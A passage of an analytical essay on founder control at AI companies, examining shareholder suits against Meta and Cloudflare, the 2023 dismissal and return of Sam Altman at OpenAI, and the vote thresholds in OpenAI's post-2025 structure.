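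Meta, which also develops AI models, announced a similar plan five days after Laster's ruling. It would give stockholders one new non-voting share per share they own, so that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could sell stock and keep about 61% of the votes. Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports ten lawsuits, with the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the Danish pension company PFA among the lead plaintiffs. They estimate that he could raise nearly $24 billion from the first shares he would be free to sell. Meta, then called Facebook, dropped a similar plan in 2017 after stockholders sued.

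Meta has agreed not to issue the new shares until after a trial that starts on April 19, 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that the delay also holds up a $60 billion stock sale meant to help pay for Meta's AI investments. A lawyer writing in The Legal 500 about Anthropic's prospectus expects Meta to do better than Cloudflare because Zuckerberg's votes are already secure.

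Neither suit asks the court to dismiss a founder, but the Cloudflare case could make dismissal possible. If Prince and Zatlyn lose their majority, the other stockholders could elect a board willing to replace them. Zuckerberg would remain in control even if he lost in court, but he would have to give up some votes whenever he sold enough stock.

The same lawyer concludes that founders should put their control in the charter before selling the first public share, as Anthropic's founders and Musk at SpaceX did. Their stockholders can't easily complain that the founders took votes from them, because the terms were in the prospectus. The Delaware suits may therefore push AI founders to secure permanent control before there are public stockholders to object.

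### Whether shareholders' suits serve the mission

Supporters of mission boards and supporters of founder control can both object that shareholders sue over money. The Cloudflare plaintiffs' expert valued the founders' benefit from the plan at more than $4 billion, and the Meta plaintiffs complain that Zuckerberg would enrich himself without giving up control. Even if the plaintiffs are right, their suits protect investors from founders but don't protect the public from founders or investors.

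Stockholders could even use a PBC's balancing duty against its mission, because their financial interests are one of the three things directors must weigh. If Anthropic held back a model for a year at a cost of billions, anyone with $2 million of its stock could argue that the board had given returns too little weight. The directors would probably win under section 365(b), but only after spending time and money defending a cautious decision. The stockholders who sued in the MPower case were also protecting their own share of the company.

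A defender of shareholder power can answer that some of the Meta plaintiffs are pension funds with money in thousands of companies. A disaster caused by one AI company could damage their other investments, so they have a financial reason to want caution that a founder with one enormous holding may lack. This argument is reasonable, and it gives pension funds a better claim to speak for the public than most investors have. But these funds sued over Meta's stock structure, where they could estimate in dollars what Zuckerberg stood to gain, and the risk that a model might cause a disaster is much harder to put in a complaint.

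Attorneys general don't have shareholders' conflict of interest, because they gain nothing when a company's shares rise. But they supervise charities, and founders decide at the outset whether to create one. OpenAI's founders did create a charity in 2015, and their successors have been negotiating with two attorneys general about it. Anthropic's founders, who had worked under OpenAI's structure, chose a public benefit corporation.

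## Can a board's formal power prevail against staff and investors? OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nearly every legal power that supporters of a mission board ask for. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman as CEO on Friday, November 17, and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. The reversal challenges the assumption, common among people who disagree about who should be able to remove a founder, that the removal will last once the right people have voted for it.

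A legal power to dismiss a founder may be of little use when people the company needs oppose the dismissal, or OpenAI's directors may have badly used a power that others could use well. Which explanation is right matters most for mission boards, but also for Anthropic's Trust and any court that orders a founder's removal, because staff can threaten to leave with a founder no matter who orders the removal.

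### How the board found a fourth vote

The three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, could not outvote Altman and Greg Brockman without the third founder on the board, Ilya Sutskever.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he could act, according to his October 2025 testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had been waiting for a board on which most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", and his chance came when several directors left in quick succession.

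In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He discussed her leaving the board with Altman and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman's had then taken her seat, a vote to dismiss Altman would have ended in a tie.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo about Altman, followed by another about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

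### From the vote to the reversal

The four directors voted on Thursday, November 16, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They gave no advance notice to the people the decision would affect and gave Altman no chance to respond.

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. The directors wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO. Brockman, the chair, lost his seat on the board, but the directors announced that he would stay at the company and report to the new CEO.

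Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relays a report that three more people had left by that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend the directors found that they had little support inside the company. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these.

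Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival, would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. He said he was unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were much more receptive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. This is one participant's recollection two years later, but if it is right, the directors had no settled plan for who would run OpenAI after the first few days.

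Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had appointed interim CEO, was meanwhile trying to rehire Altman. He texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

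Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then proposed to bring Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. On Monday, November 20, a letter circulated in which employees, including Sutskever, threatened to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and stepped down themselves. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that over 750 employees signed, more than 90% of the company.

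The employees also had money at stake. They were expecting to sell some of their shares to investors in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman's return was public by Wednesday. A week later, Altman and Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, set out the terms in messages to staff that OpenAI published. Taylor would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Murati would return to her old job. Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. A committee of the new board would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

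Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman rejoined the board at first, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, remained a director.

### The directors' reasons

For two and a half years, the public knew little about the board's reasons beyond the phrase "not consistently candid". Toner gave some further reasons in a 2024 podcast, and much more came out in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

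Sutskever's memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever thought this was reducing trust and productivity at the company. At the trial he called such conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of AGI, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

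Jurors watched Toner's recorded testimony on May 7. She described a "pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). She traced the dismissal to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns. The way she learned of ChatGPT's launch hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board knowing little about the company's affairs (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). A former director who had voted against Altman testified that his deceptions had created a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

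Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, gave some support to the complaint about oversight by testifying that the board had expressed extreme concern that ChatGPT was released without any communication to it. Her testimony should be treated with some caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but it matches what Toner said.

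Murati is a more useful witness because she criticized Altman and still wanted him to remain CEO. She said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In an example that bears directly on safety, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked under oath whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

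### Altman's answer

Altman testified on May 12 that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider. He expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings and said he had returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. He also said he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

He was less forthcoming about particular accusations. Gold and Delouya report that when Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, put the former directors' complaints to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. This doesn't tell us much, since any careful witness in a lawsuit worth billions would avoid agreeing with a hostile lawyer's summary. Molo also pressed him about his conditions for returning, which Molo said had included the old board's departure and approval of new directors by Satya Nadella, the CEO of Microsoft.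 A lawyer's question isn't evidence that Nadella had a veto, though Microsoft did get a board observer.

The jury's verdict, which turned on timing, left the question of his honesty open.

### What WilmerHale found and what OpenAI kept private

The new board commissioned the fullest inquiry into the dismissal. On December 8, 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024.

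The summary that OpenAI released through the committee supports each side on some points. In the old directors' favor, WilmerHale found that their November 17 statement accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. They had believed that firing Altman would ease problems among the company's managers.

WilmerHale found that the board had removed Altman hastily and without a full inquiry, and had not foreseen that this would destabilize the company. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

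That last finding seems to conflict with Murati's testimony about the safety review. Both can be true if the directors objected to Altman misleading her rather than to the model itself. But a CEO who misstates what the lawyers said about a safety review creates a safety problem, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A mission board could therefore reasonably refuse to separate trust from safety as the summary does.

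WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is also weaker than it may sound. A board can dismiss a CEO who has committed no crime and whose conduct doesn't compel dismissal. WilmerHale's public findings don't include a conclusion that the dismissal was wrong.

OpenAI didn't publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). The summary names no witness and gives no example of what Altman said or failed to say, so an outsider can't check whether the evidence was weak or merely embarrassing. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and they recommended that the board endorse his return. Directors who had started by reinstating a CEO would have found it awkward to announce four months later that he should go, though that doesn't prove they were biased. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but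 also that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

### Did the staff and Microsoft hold the real power?

Three explanations for the board's defeat imply different outcomes if the directors had published their evidence on the Friday. If the staff and Microsoft held the real power, most employees would still have threatened to leave. If the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly, many employees would have waited to hear more. If the grounds for the dismissal were too weak, publishing them would have made the board's position worse.

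Sutskever's change of mind is the best evidence that people outside the board held the power. He had wanted Altman dismissed for a year and had written a memo making the case for it, yet he signed the letter for Altman's return within three days of the announcement. He testified that he had feared "the company would be destroyed"; nobody had persuaded him that Altman was honest. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) quotes him calling his reversal a "Hail Mary". Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence in the memo, also thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

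Microsoft's role is disputed. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, McCauley remembered that Nadella had wanted to restore things to the way they were, and that the directors had disagreed. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged helping Altman to return. These accounts can all be true, because Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and so didn't need to demand Altman's reinstatement.

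By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026) reports Nadella's testimony that the partnership had created a "massive dependence" on OpenAI, because Microsoft was leaving much of its core development to OpenAI and couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for its partner. But Microsoft depended on the people who built the models and could do without OpenAI's board if they would come to Microsoft, so this dependence gave the directors less protection than they might have hoped.

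Even so, the staff and Microsoft couldn't force the directors to do anything. Nobody outside the board could vote them out, and four directors willing to lose the company could have kept their seats. They would have kept the nonprofit, its contracts and its existing models, while many of the researchers built new ones at Microsoft with no board overseeing them on behalf of a mission. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred Altman's return to that. Microsoft's offer therefore weakened Toner's argument, since destroying OpenAI would have stopped dangerous work only if its staff had nowhere else to do it.

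It is uncertain how many of the signatories would have left. Altman wrote the following week that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee. A handful had resigned but soon reversed their decisions, so the directors gave way to a threat that almost nobody had carried out. Signing was the easier choice for some, because refusing could have been awkward for anyone who expected Altman to win. Others may have signed out of loyalty, anger at the lack of an explanation or worry about the share sale, and the number of signatures doesn't show how common each motive was.

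### Did the directors lose a dismissal they could have won?

Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. His account is more believable because he is admitting his own mistakes as well as those of the other board members.

The directors also misjudged Brockman and Murati, the two people they most needed. They announced that Brockman would stay without getting his agreement, after removing him from the board and dismissing Altman, his closest colleague. Murati, whom they appointed CEO in Altman's place, had supplied most of the screenshots for the memo, and the directors may have taken this as support for a dismissal. According to one summary of her deposition, she privately supported their decision at first while talking to Altman about his return. She testified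 that she wanted him to remain CEO and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. On either account, she wouldn't defend their decision.

The directors weakened their position most by not explaining why they had fired Altman. Nadella asked directors what "not consistently candid" meant and felt that they could have told him about the incidents behind it. He called their conduct "amateur city". He had an interest in making the directors look incompetent, since Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to subvert the nonprofit. But Murati, who had no such interest, had also asked them for an explanation.

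The board had good reasons to say nothing before the vote. Its majority was fragile, and Sutskever believed that Altman would break it up if he heard of the plan. Publishing the memo could also have exposed Murati, who still had to work with Altman, and might have led him to sue for defamation. But the board also said little after the vote, when these reasons were much weaker because Altman already knew who had voted against him and the staff were deciding whether to sign.

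Directors at the grocery chain Market Basket expected a revolt and suspended their chief executive and his allies before investigating. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman outright, left his allies in place and had not prepared for a revolt. But Market Basket's directors had an advantage, because no competitor could plausibly have hired the chain's entire workforce over a weekend.

### Were the grounds too weak?

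Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer in his deposition showed that the memo contained more hearsay than a board should want. Murati had told him that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investment firm Altman once ran. She was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. He also relied on Murati's word alone when he accused Brockman of essentially having been fired by an earlier employer, and he didn't ask Brockman about it. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that directors speak to two other employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He said "It didn't occur to me" when the lawyer asked why he hadn't interviewed the people he named.

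The accusation about the safety review also relied on secondhand information. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to the safety board. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon. He thought at the time that he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, but later realized he didn't. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

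This suggests that the directors prepared their case carelessly, though their accusation may still have been true. Murati later testified about what Altman had told her, and her account broadly matches the accusation. Toner and Zilis both said the board had not been kept informed about ChatGPT. The evidence available in 2026 was better than what the directors had collected in 2023, and they could have obtained some of it before they acted by interviewing a few people who worked in the same building.

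Weak grounds also don't explain the employees' revolt well, because almost none of the employees knew the grounds. They saw one sentence about candor. If that seemed too little to justify dismissing a popular CEO, the problem was what the board disclosed. The memo's weakness could have mattered more to the directors, since people who have checked their evidence are usually better able to withstand pressure. But Sutskever testified that he had learned nothing since to change his view of the safety-review episode, and he said he reversed himself because he feared for the company.

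Murati believed that Altman had been dishonest but still thought OpenAI was better off with him, which suggests a more modest version of the explanation. The board's grounds may have been good enough to dismiss the CEO of an ordinary company, but not to persuade colleagues to accept the likely damage from dismissing Altman. That damage was likely to be severe largely because of how the staff and Microsoft could respond.

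The directors probably lost in four days because they handled the firing badly, and they had so little room for error because the staff and Microsoft had so much power. Their weak grounds for firing Altman mattered much less. It is harder to say whether competent directors would have won. Fewer employees would surely have signed the letter threatening to leave, but even a third of OpenAI's researchers leaving together for Microsoft would have done serious harm.

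### What a prepared board could have done

The directors needed a successor who knew the evidence, agreed with the decision and had promised to stay for at least several months. They could have found one quietly before the vote, perhaps outside the company, where they hurriedly found Shear on Sunday. An outsider would have had less influence with the staff than Murati, but Murati ended up using hers against the directors.

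The directors could also have suspended Altman for a month while someone checked the memo. This would have answered the complaint that he had no chance to respond and given employees a reason to wait before resigning. But it would also have given Altman a month to organize, and Sutskever, whose vote the directors needed for a majority, might have changed his mind in that time.

Disclosing two or three verifiable incidents would have helped the board more than 52 pages of screenshots. The directors could have told staff that Altman had misinformed a senior executive about a legal opinion on a safety review, once they had confirmed this with Kwon and obtained Murati's consent. They could have given Nadella a fuller account in private within the hour. Some employees would still have thought the offense too small to justify firing him, but they would have been arguing about Altman's conduct rather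 than the board's motives.

The employees' shares were a harder problem. The board could promise that it supported the share sale at an $86 billion valuation, but it couldn't force investors to buy at that price from a company in turmoil. It could have waited until the sale closed, so that nobody would lose a payout by accepting the dismissal, but employees who have just been paid can afford to quit. It would be better to pay people over time for staying through a change of CEO, which at least gives them a reason not to leave with the old one.

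Only a contract agreed in advance could have dealt with Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. When Microsoft was negotiating its investments, OpenAI could have asked it not to recruit OpenAI's staff for a year after any change of CEO, and to keep supplying computing power during that year. The computing guarantee looks more realistic than the hiring ban, which might not have survived a legal challenge because California law restricts agreements that limit where people can work. But OpenAI was in a poor position to demand either, since it was asking Microsoft for billions of dollars at the time.

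Most of these preparations would have been hard to make in the week of the vote. A board that wants to be able to dismiss its CEO has to make them while relations are still good, and the CEO, who runs negotiations with investors and knows the senior staff, will usually notice.

### What one case can show about formal power

The OpenAI case shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a founder doesn't guarantee that the founder will stay out. The directors held that right under rules their opponents didn't successfully challenge, and WilmerHale agreed that they were entitled to use it, but Sam Altman still returned as CEO.

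The board's formal power still mattered in this case. Without it, Altman would not have lost his board seat for almost four months, OpenAI would not have commissioned the review, and Taylor and Summers would probably not have joined the board. Despite their influence, the staff and Microsoft needed the directors' agreement before Altman could return. A founder with a veto like Musk's at SpaceX would not have had to negotiate.

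Klaassen lost his job at Allegro because he delayed, even though he had a majority of the votes. Altman had no such majority, but he was back within days because his supporters acted before the new arrangements had settled. In both disputes, people's actions in the first week or two seem to have mattered at least as much as what the documents allowed.

OpenAI in 2023 was also unusual in having fewer than a thousand employees, a partner rich enough to hire them all and a pending share sale. A larger company might depend less on its founder, and its staff would be harder to hire away as a group. But far more money might also depend on the founder's return. We can't tell from one reversal which of these effects is stronger. A better test would be a board that, unlike OpenAI's, had checked its evidence, found a willing successor and secured its supply of computing before it dismissed a popular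 founder.

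## Can those bound by removal rules rewrite them? OpenAI after 2023

A founder who survives a dismissal has reason to change the rules that allowed it. Altman returned as OpenAI's CEO in November 2023 and rejoined the nonprofit's board in March 2024. By the end of 2025, the directors had proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company, dropped the idea, and adopted a new structure in which dismissing Altman can take more votes than before.

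The directors could do most of this themselves, because they were the nonprofit's only members and nobody else inside OpenAI could veto a change they agreed on. Two state attorneys general were the main obstacle.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

After Altman's return, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and the people they appointed, chose everyone who joined the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors after the October 2025 restructuring. Only one of them, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman.

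In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that included a former OpenAI employee, estimated from press reports in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have held 9% to 19% of the company. With only a minority stockholder's rights, the nonprofit could not have dismissed Altman or chosen the directors who could.

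OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. According to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, the company wrote that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The investors had no votes, but they had attached deadlines to their money. If OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, the $6.6 billion it had raised in October 2024 would turn into debt. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* adds that a later round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, required a restructuring by the end of 2025.

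Former employees, labor groups, other nonprofits and Musk opposed the plan. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But OpenAI still disputed its critics' case. Ten days later, it told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions".

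The directors may have had a reason of their own to keep nonprofit control. In February 2025, the month OpenAI rejected Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights that could fend off an unwanted takeover. The report, which Not For Private Gain cites, noted that companies commonly use such rights to "entrench the power of founders". A nonprofit that nobody can outvote protects the current management, as well as the mission, from a hostile buyer.

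The announcement in May left important details open. Jill Horwitz, a charity law scholar, asked Engadget whether the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors forever. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, said that a majority of ordinary shares would give the nonprofit control only until the company issued more, and that a special class of stock with the right to elect directors would be more stable. Later that month, *Not For Private Gain* cited press reports that nobody had yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors.

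### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, as Dorff had suggested. It holds the Class N shares, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Selling more ordinary shares to investors doesn't weaken these rights.

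Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation has the sole power to appoint and remove directors. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement in which OpenAI accepted the state's conditions, uses the word "sole" only for appointments. Not For Private Gain found that this is because OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets two thirds of the stockholders remove directors. The other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation fills the empty seats. If every share had one vote, holders of about 90% of the shares the Foundation didn't own would have had to agree to a removal it opposed.

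Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the CEO directly. Now the Foundation, much like Anthropic's trustees, chooses the directors who can dismiss him. However, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone.

The directors' reason for dismissing Altman would also affect what they could consider. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. On other issues, they have the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC board. So if a CEO had misled them about a safety review, they could probably disregard the likely fall in the company's value when voting on whether to dismiss him. If they classified the same conduct as a breakdown of trust, as WilmerHale did with the events of 2023, they would have to weigh that fall. OpenAI hasn't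 publicly defined "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the company's compliance that September.

### What the attorneys general required

California's conditions limit Altman's influence over the people who supervise him. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. Altman therefore can't join the nominating committee, whereas Anthropic put its co-founder Daniela Amodei on its equivalent committee.

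These conditions are weaker than they look in two ways. First, OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members are independent. Second, the committee rule applies only to OpenAI Group, but the Foundation appoints that company's directors. Altman sits on the Foundation's board and can vote there unless a conflict-of-interest rule bars him.

California also required the Foundation to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes a similar promise of advance notice of "significant changes in corporate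 governance".

OpenAI can't cancel the California agreement alone, because ending it takes both parties' written consent, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. These terms make the agreement harder to rewrite than anything the directors adopted by themselves. But the Foundation's board can still decide to give up the Class N stock, and with it control of OpenAI Group. The state would get a warning but couldn't veto the decision. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the charity.

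California's conditions also don't mention how many votes it takes to dismiss the CEO. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to change its bylaws only if the change would disproportionately harm the Foundation's rights as the Class N holder. Raising the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman wouldn't obviously do that, and it isn't on the list of changes that require notice.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

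The Foundation's approval would be a better safeguard if its board and OpenAI Group's had different members. When OpenAI announced the structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance".

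Two boards with no members in common could give the CEO contradictory orders, and the Foundation's directors would know less about the company. But a board that can replace another is supposed to correct that board's mistakes, and directors who sit on both would seldom dismiss themselves. *Not For Private Gain* argues that if most of the shared directors are loyal to the company first, the Foundation's power over appointments is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That power would then mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

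The directors must advance the mission when they serve on the Foundation's board, but on OpenAI Group's board they must also balance stockholders' interests, except on safety and security issues. California requires outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer to train them on this difference every year.

Both states also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had not designated one by early September 2026. In July it instead added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's website profiles both men's companies as customers, so they have business interests to set aside, though this doesn't prove that either would side with Altman.

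Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Christiano wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so Altman is unlikely to have picked him for his deference.

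Delaware requires two Foundation directors who don't serve on OpenAI Group's board, and Christiano meets that condition if he stays off it. California's wording is stricter because it requires a "current" director besides Kolter, which in October 2025 meant someone already on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that means one of the directors who sit on both boards would have to give up their seat at OpenAI Group.

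### How many votes it takes to dismiss Altman

Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the CEO takes two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The new rule became public in May 2026 through David Schizer's analysis for Musk's suit, summarized in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026).

The effect depends on the size of the board, because directors can't cast fractions of a vote. In the table below, Altman is the only employee on the board and every director takes part.

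| Non-employee directors | Simple majority of them | Majority of the whole board, with Altman voting | Two thirds of the non-employee directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

When Schizer testified, OpenAI Group had six non-employee directors, so removing Altman required four votes under either a two-thirds rule or a simple majority. Vélez and Vince have since joined, which makes eight if nobody has left. The two-thirds rule now requires six votes, one more than a majority of either the eight or all nine directors.

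If a shared director stepped down to satisfy California, seven would remain and the number of votes required would fall to five. A majority of those seven would be four, but a majority of the whole board would be five, the same as the requirement. The whole-board majority is the fairer comparison because Altman could vote under the old rule.

Attendance can make a larger difference. Under Delaware's usual rules, five of nine directors are a quorum, and the votes of three are then enough to act. As Drecksler describes it, the requirement is two-thirds of all the non-employee directors, so six would have to agree however many attended.

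Drecksler's summary says Schizer noted that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to remain CEO, which doesn't fit the rule the summary describes. With six non-employee directors voting, two supporters would leave four opponents, enough to dismiss him, so he would have needed three supporters. The figure would be right if the rule required two thirds of all seven voting directors, including Altman, because dismissing him would then have taken five votes. Under that version, the rule already made a difference in May 2026. The wording of the bylaw would show which version is correct.

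### Replacing directors first

The Foundation can get around the two-thirds rule by changing who votes. If five of OpenAI Group's eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and three don't, the motion fails by one vote.

This example assumes that the Foundation has 11 directors (Altman, the eight who sit on both boards, Kolter and Christiano) and acts by simple majority, as the nonprofit did under its 2016 bylaws. The five critics then need one more vote, from Kolter or Christiano, to reach the six required to remove one of Altman's three supporters from OpenAI Group's board. That leaves seven non-employee directors on the Group board. Two thirds of seven, rounded up, is five, so the five critics can dismiss Altman.

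If both Kolter and Christiano wanted Altman out, the support of four shared directors would be enough to oust him. Those six could remove two of Altman's four supporters from OpenAI Group's board, leaving six non-employee directors. The four critics would then make up exactly two thirds of them, so Altman could lose his job even though only half of the original eight non-employee directors opposed him.

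The Foundation's board is therefore the first place to count Altman's supporters. Each director who serves only on that board makes this route easier, which gives critics good reason to press for more of them. But if the Foundation also adopted a two-thirds rule for replacing directors, his opponents would need eight of its board's 11 votes, and the route would be much harder to use.

It is also slower than a single vote. The Foundation's board would have to meet before OpenAI Group's, because Altman could refuse to sign a written consent. As a Foundation director, he would be entitled to notice of that meeting. Removing a colleague from OpenAI Group's board would warn him, which Sutskever took care to avoid in 2023, and even a few hours could be enough for him to call investors and senior staff.

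The Foundation route does have a legal advantage, because the critics, as Foundation directors, can act for the mission without weighing stockholders' returns, even in disputes unrelated to safety.

### Protection against haste or entrenchment?

OpenAI's directors could defend the two-thirds rule by pointing to the rushed dismissal of 2023. Requiring broader agreement makes a dismissal less likely to depend on one wavering director, as the 2023 dismissal depended on Sutskever. Leaving employees out of the count is also sensible, since they work for the CEO and may want his job or fear losing their own.

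But the rule wouldn't have prevented that dismissal. The four directors who voted for it were two thirds of a board of six. Only three of the six were not employees, and all three voted to dismiss Altman. If two thirds of the non-employee directors had been enough by itself, any two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have dismissed him without Sutskever.

A high threshold also does little to slow directors down, since six people can agree on a rushed dismissal in a weekend just as four can. A rule meant to prevent haste would require an investigation, a chance for the CEO to respond, or a suspension before a final vote. Any of these would have addressed WilmerHale's criticism of the old board more directly.

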